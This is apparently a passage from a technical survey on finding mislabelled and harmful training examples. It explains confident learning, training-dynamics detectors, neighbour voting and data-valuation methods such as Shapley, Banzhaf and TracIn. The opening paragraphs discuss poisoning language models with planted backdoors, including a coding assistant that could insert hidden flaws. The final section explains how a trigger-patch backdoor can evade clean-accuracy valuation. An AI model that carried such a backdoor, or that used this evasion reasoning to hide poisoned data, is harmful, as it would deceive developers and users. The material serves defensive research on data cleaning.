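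Souly and colleagues showed that a small, fixed number of documents is enough to plant a simple behaviour in a base model. A complex behaviour can survive post-training, as Hu and colleagues showed, but they needed about 2,000 times as many documents to get high success rates. No experiment, even at small scale, has shown a few hundred documents planting a complex behaviour that reliably survives full post-training.

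Hu's backdoor also produced the same fixed command every time. Researchers do not know whether poisoned web text could teach a coding assistant to insert a different hidden flaw into each program it works on, which would be harder to spot. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that trains the model on a larger share of high-quality text. That stage might remove a backdoor, or strengthen it if some of the poisoned text passes for high-quality text.

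## How are mislabelled examples found?

To find wrong labels without people reading every example, a program needs other evidence of what each label should be. It can use a model's predictions, how a model learns each example, the labels of similar examples, or a language model's judgement. Any of these can contradict a correct but unusual label.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, the method behind the 2021 audit of ten test sets, compares the given labels with a classifier's predictions. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) divided each dataset into four parts, trained a classifier on three of them, and used it to predict the labels of the fourth. They repeated this until every example had an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a classifier that had not been trained on that example. Otherwise, a network could memorise a wrong label during training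 and then predict it.

Each prediction gives a probability for every class. Here is an invented set of ten images:

| Image | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |
| 4 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cat |
| 5 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cat |
| 6 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog |
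| 7 | Dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | Dog |
| 8 | Dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | Dog |
| 9 | Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| 10 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |

The next step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class across the examples with that label. For "cat" it is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 6 = 0.75, and for "dog" it is (0.85 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.55. The lower threshold for dogs makes up for the classifier being less sure about dogs in general.

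An image counts as a likely cat if its cat probability is at least 0.75, and as a likely dog if its dog probability is at least 0.55. (If an image reached both thresholds, the more probable class would win.) Image 9 reaches neither, so it stays out of the count:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 |

To estimate how common each combination is in the whole dataset, confident learning scales each row to the true number of images with that label. The "dog" row has only three of its four images, so its counts become 1.33 and 2.67. Dividing everything by ten gives the estimated joint distribution:

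| Given label | Truly cat | Truly dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of error add up to 0.23, so about 23% of the labels are probably wrong.

The standard version flags images whose likely class differs from the given label, here images 6 and 10. Another version uses the joint distribution to decide how many images to flag in each class, then flags those with the lowest probability for their given label. Here it would flag one "cat" and one "dog", the same two images. A simpler rule, flagging every image for which the classifier gives another class a higher probability than the given label, would also flag image 9, which might be a mislabelled cat or just a dog that is hard to recognise.

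Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning finds every error if three conditions hold. The chance of an error must depend only on an example's true class, each label must be more probable for examples of its own class than for examples of any other, and the classifier's probabilities must not be too far off. Real errors often break the first condition, as those in CIFAR-10N do. The method also fails when the classifier has learned the errors as a pattern, as happened with the memos labelled "letter" in RVL-CDIP.

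Most of the time is spent training the classifiers. On CIFAR-10, cross-validation took an hour and finding the errors took less than a minute. Using a classifier already trained on ImageNet, the researchers searched more than a million WebVision images in three minutes on a laptop.

When they deliberately changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the standard version had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.86. With 50,000 training images, this means it found about 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels and also flagged about 4,200 correct ones. On ImageNet's real training labels, they checked a random sample of 500 flags from another version and found a problem in 58%. These problems included images with several valid labels and overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub". Flags may also differ from the errors a person would pick out, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*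 (2021) reports for CIFAR-10.

### What a network learns first

Other detectors rely on the early-learning effect, in which a network tends to fit correct labels before wrong ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only later memorise individual examples.

If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it pushes the network towards "dog", but training on the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird". The other birds have more influence at first, so the network usually predicts "bird" for the mislabelled photograph. Theory supports this explanation for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), such networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first.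 Random label errors correlate only weakly with the inputs, so the network memorises them late.

The simplest way to use this effect is small-loss selection, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled. The loss for an example is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to its given label, so a label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Co-Teaching trains two networks side by side, each on examples that have a low loss under the other. Small-loss selection adds little computation to training, but it works only if the loss is measured before the network memorises the wrong labels.

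Averaging over many passes through the data, called epochs, makes the result depend less on timing. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, used the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. In each epoch, an example's margin is the logit of its given label minus the highest logit of any other class. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of these margins:

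AUM = (1/T) × Σ (logit of given label − highest other logit), summed over T epochs

The mislabelled bird has a negative margin for most of training because its "bird" logit is higher than its "dog" logit.

The method also needs a cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues moved a random sample of training examples into an invented extra class, so their labels were all certain to be wrong. They flagged any other example whose AUM was at or below the 99th percentile of this group. The examples in the invented class can't be checked in the same run, so a second run uses a different sample. Each run stops about halfway through normal training, and the two together take about as much computation as training one network.

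AUM works badly when a large share of one class carries the same wrong label. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give every bird a "dog" probability of about 40%. In a ten-class dataset, the network gives examples in the invented class only about a 1 in 11 chance of belonging there. The mislabelled birds have higher margins than those examples, so the detector misses them. When 40% of CIFAR-10's labels were moved to a neighbouring class in this way, removing the flagged images cut the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, whereas removing all the mislabelled images would have cut it to 10.8%.

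*Dataset Cartography* (2020) describes a similar method that uses the average probability of each example's given label during training, called confidence, and how much that probability varies, called variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with high variability are ambiguous and useful for training an accurate model. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn and often have wrong labels. The method only requires storing one probability per example per epoch. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) extends it from neural networks to models made of many decision trees, recording the probability once per tree instead of once per epoch.

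Researchers also count forgetting events. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) defines these as cases where a network classifies an example correctly, then gets it wrong after a later update. Counting them takes little computation, but the count is an ambiguous signal of label errors on its own. A mislabelled example that the network never learns has no forgetting events, and neither does an easy example that it learns once and retains.

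### Correct labels that look wrong

The main problem with these detectors is that they can flag rare or difficult examples as errors. The network may learn a correctly labelled image of an uncommon dog breed slowly because training on the other dogs in the dataset does little to help classify it. In a version of CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, Pleiss and colleagues found that up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM, so removing every image with a negative AUM would have discarded them too.

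They also tested what happens to a model when a detector removes too much. One rival method, INCV, repeatedly uses cross-validation to filter out suspicious examples. The table shows the effect on datasets with their original labels:

| Dataset | Detector | Removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision, 50 classes | AUM | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| WebVision, 50 classes | INCV | 26.2% | 21.4% | 22.1% |
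| Clothing1M | AUM | 10.7% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUM | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | INCV | 27.4% | 33.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet | AUM | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet | INCV | 7.4% | 24.2% | 29.5% |

Cleaning with AUM helped most on the two web-labelled datasets and made no significant difference on ImageNet, whose builders had taken more care over labels. INCV made the model worse on all three datasets in the table, probably because it discarded many useful examples. On a 100,000-image sample of Clothing1M, however, INCV cut the error from 35.8% to 33.3%, slightly more than AUM did.

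Data cleaning can remove some correctly labelled examples and still improve a model if it also removes enough errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20% wrong labels, confident learning flagged thousands of correctly labelled images, yet removing everything it flagged raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. It also raised the best accuracy of a classifier that predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews from 86.3% to about 90%. However, Northcutt and colleagues had drawn a quarter of that training set from reviews that confident learning had already flagged. They estimated that under 4% of the labels in the full collection were wrong, so cleaning the full collection would probably help less.

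These are all average results, and an average can improve while the model gets worse at recognising a small group. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) examines a fairness method that retrains a model on the examples it got wrong, because many of them come from minority groups. As label noise increased, more of those examples were mislabelled ones from the majority, until they swamped the minority examples. A cleaning method that discarded everything the model got wrong would remove minority examples along with the mislabelled ones.

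Exempting minority groups from cleaning would not solve this, because their labels may be less accurate to begin with. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) notes that label accuracy often depends on whether a person belongs to a protected group.

A developer can also keep the flagged examples but rely on them less. DivideMix discards a suspicious label but keeps the image and trains on it as unlabelled data. Another option is to give suspicious examples less weight, though this is not necessarily safer than removing them. In tests by Pleiss and colleagues, a method that learns a weight for each example and class hardly changed the error on WebVision or ImageNet, and raised it from 33.0% to 36.4% on CIFAR-100.

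### Neighbours and captions

A program can also check a label against those of similar examples. A pretrained model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. The program then looks up the labels of each image's nearest neighbours. If an image is labelled "dog" but eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "cat", its label is suspicious.

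*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) argues for this approach because a classifier trained on noisy labels may memorise them, whereas a suitable embedding doesn't depend on them. The approach requires one pass of the data through the pretrained model and a search for neighbours. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) instead takes the embedding from the network being trained. It replaces each label with the majority vote of the neighbours, trains further on the new labels, and repeats, so that the labels and embeddings improve each other.

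Neighbour voting assumes that similar examples belong to the same class and that most nearby labels are correct. It would miss a large group of similar errors. If a search for "jaguar" returned hundreds of cars, their nearest neighbours would be other cars, all labelled "jaguar". It would also wrongly flag rare examples. If the dataset had only three photographs of an unusual breed, most of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours would show other breeds or animals.

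The usual check for captions is an image-text similarity score such as CLIP's, which takes little enough compute to run on billions of pairs. The score is reliable only if the model can interpret both the picture and the text. It works poorly on long or partly wrong captions, and it may also be low for an accurate caption of something rare in the model's training data.

*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) uses the neighbours of each image-caption pair to identify wrong captions. In tests on eight datasets against 12 other methods, it detected errors more than 3% better. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely generated text matches the wording of human examples, captioning models trained on the filtered data scored over 2 points higher than models trained on the noisy data.

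### Results on real errors

Most detectors perform much better in tests with artificial errors than on real ones. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva compared detectors that use a classifier's predictions during or after training in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025). They measured the share of wrong labels each detector missed. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so this is also the share of its flags that fell on correct labels.

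The first column of results uses artificial errors and the others use real ones. The last row shows what random flagging would miss, calculated from each dataset's error rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 20% uniform noise | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, standard version | 23.8% | 52.5% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| Loss at the end of training | 9.0% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
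| AUM | 7.1% | 23.9% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
| Cartography's average probability | 7.6% | 25.2% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 7.2% | 23.4% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Random flagging | 80% | 91% | 62% | 81% |

The fifth row shows a new detector from Pickler and colleagues, which averages the probability of each class over all epochs and then compares the given label's average with the highest average among the other classes. It was among the best in nearly all 17 of their tests, though its lead over AUM was small. But it missed about a quarter to a third of the wrong labels in the three real datasets in the table. CIFAR-10N's lower rate of wrong labels explains only part of the difference from the artificial test. On another version of CIFAR-10N, with 40% wrong labels, the detector missed 12.6% of them, compared with 5.7% when half the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong at random.

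The test was somewhat unfair to the standard version of confident learning, which sets its own number of examples to flag. When that number was below the limit, the researchers filled the remaining places with randomly selected examples. They therefore ran a second comparison in which both methods flagged the number of examples set by confident learning. The new detector still missed far fewer errors on Food-101N (40% against 68%), but the two missed nearly the same share on Clothing1M (50% against 52%).

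Cross-validation, which confident learning uses to avoid memorised labels, often did not help. AUM did better without it on all the real datasets, perhaps because each classifier in cross-validation trains on less data. Cross-validation helped some detectors on datasets where the network had already memorised many errors, but stopping training earlier would usually avoid this memorisation.

Clothing1M also has a class in which 149 of the checked labels were correct and 1,185 were wrong. Most detectors did no better on it than random flagging. Classes like this most need cleaning, but a developer without verified labels would have no warning that the detector had failed.

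Pickler and colleagues excluded neighbour-based methods and image-text models because these depend on outside data, so the table doesn't show whether such methods would do better. Detectors for missing or misplaced boxes in object detection have a similar weakness on real data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* tested three of them on real annotation errors, and all did worse than in earlier tests on artificial errors.

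Better calibration may also improve a detector. A detector is well calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested this on 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by simple automatic rules. Such rules make more realistic errors than changing labels at random. But the tests used a validation set with no wrong labels, which someone cleaning a web crawl may not have.

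### Relabelling with people and language models

A developer can ask someone to check a flagged example instead of removing it. This protects rare examples as long as the reviewer recognises them, and the detector's ranking then only sets the order in which flagged examples are checked.

Language models can help make that choice. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) concerns two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. People checked 375 items and found errors in about 42%. In the paper's system, a language model directs reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong, which greatly reduced the number they had to read without lowering the quality of their corrections. The accuracy of several leading models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points when they were scored against the corrected answers. The models had not changed, so this shows the value of cleaning a test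 set, not a training set.

A language model can also propose the new label. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) does this for labels of emotion and moral judgement. The method shows the model labelled examples, including the text to be checked with its current label, and has the model label that text again. The model could copy the current label, so when it gives a different one, the method treats the original as doubtful and replaces it with the model's answer, keeping the text in the dataset. Human evaluation supported the corrections, but on subjective questions this method could replace a minority's reasonable view with a more common one.

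Language models also make labelling errors. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites research in which the choice of model and prompt substantially changed the labels, and some models favoured whichever label came first in the prompt. Two developers who cleaned the same dataset with different prompts could therefore get different labels, and they would need people to check a sample to know which labels were better.

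## How do data-valuation methods score an example?

Data valuation scores an example by how it affects a model, whereas the detectors in the previous section check whether a label fits its example. An example gets a low score if the model does worse with it in the training set than without it. In principle, this can expose damaged inputs as well as wrong labels.

### Leaving one example out

Every data-valuation method needs a measure of success, which researchers call the utility, U(S). It is usually the accuracy of a model trained on S, a subset of the training examples, when tested on a separate validation set. If S is empty, U(S) is the accuracy of the best model that always gives the same answer.

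The simplest score is the leave-one-out value. Train a model on the full training set N, train another without example i, and subtract:

LOO(i) = U(N) − U(N without i)

A mislabelled example should have a negative value because the model does better without it. Computing the values of n examples this way takes n + 1 rounds of training.

Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) point out in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* that this method fails on duplicates. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.5 with no training data and 0.7 after training on a photograph, and a second copy of the photograph adds nothing. Removing either copy leaves the accuracy at 0.7, so both have a leave-one-out value of zero, although together they raise accuracy by 0.2. Duplicates can also hide errors. If a crawl collects two copies of a mislabelled photograph, the model can still learn the wrong label from one copy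 after the other is removed.

Small validation sets cause another problem, because removing a single training example will often leave the measured accuracy unchanged. In OpenDataVal, Jiang and colleagues scored 1,000 training examples with a validation set of 100, so accuracy could change only in steps of one percentage point.

### Data Shapley

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed scoring each example by how much it adds to a model's accuracy across training sets of every size. They divided the accuracy among the training examples with a formula from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley had used in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

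Take an invented training set with two correctly labelled examples, A and B, and a mislabelled one, C:

| Training set | Utility |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.70 |
| C alone | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.85 |

The marginal contribution of an example to a subset S is the change in utility when the example joins it, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). The Shapley value first averages these contributions over all subsets of the same size, then averages the results over all sizes:

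φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ Δⱼ(i), summed over j = 0 to n − 1

Here Δⱼ(i) is the average contribution of i to subsets with j other examples. B contributes the same as A, so the table shows only A and C:

| Examples already in the set | A adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| One (average of two cases) | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Two | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05 |
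| Average of the three rows | 0.217 | −0.083 |

The Data Shapley values of A, B and C add up to 0.35, the full training set's gain over the empty one (0.85 − 0.50). The leave-one-out values, in the "Two" row, are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.05, which add up to 0.45, more than the whole gain. Both methods rank C last, but C looks less harmful under leave-one-out because A and B are always there to outweigh it. Data Shapley also handles the duplicate photographs better. Each copy adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 0.1.

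Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley formula with three conditions. An example that never changes the utility gets zero, two examples with identical effects get the same value, and if the utility is a sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, describe a family of values, called semivalues, that satisfy all three. Leave-one-out is one of them, so Ghorbani and Zou are wrong that it fails these conditions and that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiple, satisfies them. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies a fourth condition, efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the total gain. Efficiency makes sense for paying people for their data, one of the uses Ghorbani and Zou had in mind. It matters much less for finding bad examples, which depends only on the ranking.

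The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the examples, and 1,000 examples have a number of subsets that is 302 digits long. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by adding the examples one at a time in a random order, retraining after each and recording the change in accuracy. Once accuracy is close to that of the full training set, they stop and count the remaining contributions as zero. They then repeat the process with a new order. This is still slow, since OpenDataVal uses at least 300 orders by default, which could mean 300,000 rounds of training for 1,000 examples if no order stopped early.

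### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Data Shapley gives every subset size the same weight. Kwon and Zou argue that this is a poor choice because adding one example to a large subset has very little effect, which random variation can easily hide. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, 10% of them mislabelled. The mislabelled examples clearly contributed less than the others in small subsets, but the two were hard to tell apart in subsets of more than about 150 examples.

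Beta Shapley therefore gives small subsets more weight. Its weight for subsets with j other examples is

wⱼ = (n − 1 choose j) × B(j + β, n − j − 1 + α) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics. Setting α and β to 1 gives Data Shapley. Raising α shifts weight to small subsets, while raising β shifts it to large ones and brings the result closer to leave-one-out. But very small subsets have their own drawback, since a model may fail to learn anything from one or two examples.

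Data Banzhaf addresses a different source of error, the randomness of training itself. Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ in accuracy because they started from different random numbers. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in this randomness. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley. It was 0.856 for Data Banzhaf, which gives every subset the same weight:

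φ(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)], summed over all subsets S without i

Equal weights help because no small group of utilities can influence the score much. Most subsets contain about half the examples, so Data Banzhaf mainly measures what an example adds to a half-sized training set. The next table shows the weights for the three-example training set and the values they produce.

| Method | Weight with no others | With one | With two | Value of A | Value of C |
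|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | −0.050 |
| Data Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.217 | −0.083 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.203 | −0.097 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.213 | −0.088 |

Wang and Jia also prove that Data Banzhaf has the largest "safety margin" of any semivalue. The margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the ranking of two examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every subset size. For ten examples, it is τ for leave-one-out, about 5.8τ for Data Shapley and 16τ for Data Banzhaf. The margin for Data Banzhaf grows exponentially with the number of examples, n, but the total error across all 2ⁿ subsets grows just as fast if each utility has an independent error of similar size.

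Data Banzhaf also takes less computation to estimate. A developer draws random subsets and trains one model on each. To score an example, the developer takes the average utility of the subsets that contain it and subtracts the average utility of those that don't. For C, that is 0.6125 − 0.70, or about −0.088. The developer can use every model to score every example, whereas a simpler method would need a separate set of models for each example.

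The average marginal effect, or AME, also trains models on random subsets. It then fits a LASSO regression that predicts a subset's utility from the examples in it, and uses each example's coefficient as its value. LASSO sets many examples' coefficients to exactly zero, so AME can't rank those examples against each other.

### Scoring without retraining

KNN-Shapley avoids retraining by using a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no training step and predicts labels by a vote among neighbours. Its utility is the share of a validation example's k nearest neighbours whose labels match the example's, averaged over the validation set.

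With this utility, the exact Shapley values follow from sorting the training examples by their distance to each validation example. Let mᵢ be 1 if the i-th nearest example has the same label as the validation example and 0 if not. For k = 1, the farthest example gets m_N / N, where N is the number of training examples. The calculation then works inwards:

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / i

Suppose the validation example is a cat and the three training examples, from nearest to farthest, are labeled "cat", "dog" and "cat". The third gets a score of 1/3. The second gets 1/3 + (0 − 1)/2 = −1/6, and the first gets −1/6 + (1 − 0)/1 = 5/6. If the second image is really a cat, its negative score is due to its wrong label. Each training example's final score is the average of its scores over all the validation examples.

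Computing exact Shapley values generally takes 2ᴺ model evaluations for N training examples, but *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) gives a method for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers whose running time grows roughly in proportion to N log N. The paper reports tests on up to 10 million examples. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023), Wang and Jia changed the utility to reflect the classifier's performance better, and their version found mislabelled examples more reliably on most datasets with no extra computation. The basic method counts all k neighbours equally, and *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) extends it to classifiers that give some neighbours more weight than others. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*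 (2026) applies the Banzhaf value to nearest-neighbour classifiers.

But the scores measure an example's value to the nearest-neighbour classifier, not to the network a developer may want to train. They also depend on a good measure of similarity, such as the distance between embeddings.

### Influence functions and TracIn

Other methods train a single model and use its gradients. The gradient of a loss has one number for each parameter, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.

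Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out value from the trained model. If L is the validation loss, ℓ(i) the loss on training example i, and H the Hessian of the average training loss, then removing i changes the validation loss by approximately

(1/n) × ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse Hessian estimates where the parameters would settle without that example. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the validation loss, so the example was helpful. A mislabelled example should get a negative score.

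A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so developers must approximate it. Yoon and colleagues say that these approximations generally make the results worse, and that influence functions share the main weaknesses of leave-one-out. Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024) note in *LossVal* that the theory also relies on the loss being convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural networks rarely satisfy this. The method that OpenDataVal calls "InfluenceFunction" trains models on random subsets with 70% of the data and compares the average utility with and without each example, much as the Data Banzhaf estimate does. It doesn't use gradients or a Hessian.

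TracIn, introduced in 2020, follows the training run itself. When a model takes a training step on example i with learning rate η, the validation loss falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these estimates over copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints:

TracIn(i) = Σ ηₜ × ∇ℓ(i, θₜ) · ∇L(θₜ), summed over checkpoints t

Here θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning from the example also helps on the validation set. Training on a cat image labelled "dog" should push the model away from the right answer on validation cats, so the example's dot products with their gradients should be mostly negative. TracIn needs no Hessian or retraining, but requires saved checkpoints and a gradient for every example at each one.

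### LAVA's transport distance

LAVA compares the training set with a clean validation set without using a model. It uses optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two collections are. If the training examples are piles of earth and the validation examples are holes, the transport distance is the least total work needed to fill the holes. Moving earth between two examples takes more work when they are very different.

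LAVA measures how this cost would change if an example's pile grew slightly. Solving the transport problem produces a number hᵢ for each training example, which works like a price for moving its earth. The score compares that price with the average price of the others:

hᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ hⱼ, summed over all other examples j

A high number means that the example moves the training set further from the validation set, so the sign must be reversed for corrupted examples to score low. The method is fast because it doesn't train a model, but its results depend on how cost is defined. Jiang and colleagues note that the default definition is sensitive to noise in the inputs, so a wrong label on an ordinary photograph may have little effect on the score.

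### A network that learns what to select

Yoon and colleagues use a second neural network to choose the training data. Their method, DVRL, trains this selector alongside the model it serves, called the predictor:

1. The selector looks at a batch of examples and their labels, and gives each a probability between 0 and 1.
2. A random draw based on these probabilities decides which examples to use.
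3. The predictor trains on the chosen examples.
4. The predictor's loss on a small validation set is compared with its recent average.
5. If the loss is lower than usual, the selector becomes more likely to make similar choices. If it is higher, the selector becomes less likely to do so.

DVRL uses the final selection probabilities as the data values. Choosing mislabelled examples tends to raise the validation loss, so their probabilities should fall. However, the whole selection shares one reward, so a good example drawn alongside many bad ones is penalised with them, and it takes many rounds to separate their effects. Jiang and colleagues found that DVRL's results varied more between prediction models than those of other methods.

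DVRL can handle large datasets because the selector learns a general rule instead of testing each example separately. Yoon and colleagues estimate its training overhead at about twice the compute of conventional training.

LossVal, the method from Wibiral and colleagues, scores each training example with a weight that is learned while the model trains. Training minimises the weighted training loss multiplied by the square of the transport distance between the weighted training inputs and the validation inputs. An example that the model fits badly, or that looks unlike the validation data, should end up with a lower weight. The method takes only one training run and uses the validation inputs but not their labels.

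### Models that did not train on the example

Data-OOB needs no validation set. It trains many models, each on a bootstrap sample, which is made by drawing n examples at random from the n available and allowing repeats. Any given example is missing from about 37% of these samples, and the models trained on them can judge it without having memorised its label. For classification, the score is

Data-OOB(i) = (models trained without i that predict its given label) / (models trained without i)

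With 1,000 models, Data-OOB scores each example using the predictions of the about 370 models that weren't trained on it. If only 20 of them predict "dog" for an image labelled "dog", the image scores about 0.05. Confident learning also uses out-of-sample predictions, but it compares probabilities instead of counting votes. The Data-OOB score measures how predictable a label is, not how much the example helps the model.

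Volume-based Shapley also needs no validation set. It uses the Shapley formula but defines a dataset's utility as the volume spanned by its inputs, so a more varied dataset scores higher. It ignores labels, so it can't detect wrong ones.

The table compares what the methods require.

| Method | Clean validation data | Models to train | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Yes | One per example, plus one | None |
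| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley | Yes | Up to one per example in each random order | None |
| Data Banzhaf, AME | Yes | One per random subset (1,000 in OpenDataVal) | None |
| KNN-Shapley | Yes | None | A good measure of similarity |
| Influence functions | Yes | One | Gradients and an approximate Hessian |
| TracIn | Yes | One | Gradients at saved checkpoints |
| LAVA | Yes | None | A suitable transport cost |
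| DVRL | Yes | Two networks, trained together | Many rounds of selection |
| LossVal | Inputs only | One | Gradients |
| Data-OOB | No | 1,000 in OpenDataVal | None |

### Low scores without corruption

Using these scores to clean data assumes that corrupted examples score lower than clean ones. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that makes this safe for Data Shapley. Adding any bad example to a subset must never give a higher utility than adding any clean example to the same subset, when neither is already in it. If this holds for every subset, keeping the highest-valued examples keeps the clean ones. A, B and C meet this condition. Wang and colleagues argue that datasets with mislabelled or very noisy examples generally do too, but redundant and rare examples can violate it.

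Most examples in a large training set add little because the set already contains others like them. If a million examples together raise accuracy by 0.4, their average Shapley value is 0.0000004, so an ordinary clean example scores barely higher than a useless one.

Wang and colleagues also show that very different datasets can produce the same scores. Suppose three hospitals supply data on three diseases. If each covers a different disease, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and removing any of them reduces accuracy by a third. If instead the first two hospitals both cover the same two diseases and the third covers the remaining one, all three values are still 1/3, but removing the first hospital doesn't reduce accuracy. They prove that, without assumptions about the utility, no rule based only on Shapley values is guaranteed to compare two datasets better than guessing. This is a worst-case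 result, and the scores can still work well on datasets that meet the condition above.

A rare example can score low because the validation set contains nothing like it. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a random validation set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of including no one from that group. Helping the model recognise the group then doesn't raise a correctly labelled example's score, and the example may even lower accuracy on everyone else.

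Ghorbani and Zou found a possible case of this in real data. They valued 22 British health centres by how much each centre's patient data helped to predict colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They suggest that its patients were unusual, because age was the strongest predictor overall but did not differ significantly between Nottingham patients with and without the diagnosis. The data covered only 3,180 patients, about 145 per centre on average, so the test could have missed a real difference. Either way, nothing suggests that Nottingham's records were wrong, but a developer who deleted every source with a negative value would have deleted them too.

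Corrupted examples can also score too high. Wibiral and colleagues note that most methods assume a clean validation set. If the validation labels contain the same consistent errors as the training set, such as memos labelled "letter", the mislabelled training examples will raise the measured accuracy. Duplicates can also inflate Data-OOB scores, because a model that did not train on one copy of a mislabelled photograph may well have trained on the other and memorised its label.

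### Why clean accuracy can miss a backdoor

Valuation is a reasonable way to look for poison that makes a model worse in general, because utility measures general performance. It may miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model is meant to behave normally until the trigger appears.

Suppose an attacker adds D, a photograph of a dog with a small patch in the corner and the label "cat". If the model learns to connect the patch with "cat" and nothing else changes, its accuracy on clean validation images will be the same with or without D. Then U(S ∪ {D}) = U(S) for every subset S, so D's value is zero by the first of Ghorbani and Zou's conditions. Leave-one-out, Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf also give D a value of zero. D therefore looks like a redundant clean example and ranks above C, which is only mislabelled.

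Real scores would probably not be exactly zero. A small subset may contain too few poisoned examples for a model to learn the trigger, in which case D may affect the model as an ordinary mislabelled dog would. Beta Shapley, which weights small subsets more heavily, could therefore give dirty-label poison a somewhat negative score. Clean-label poison could get a positive score, because its correct label may also teach the model something useful.

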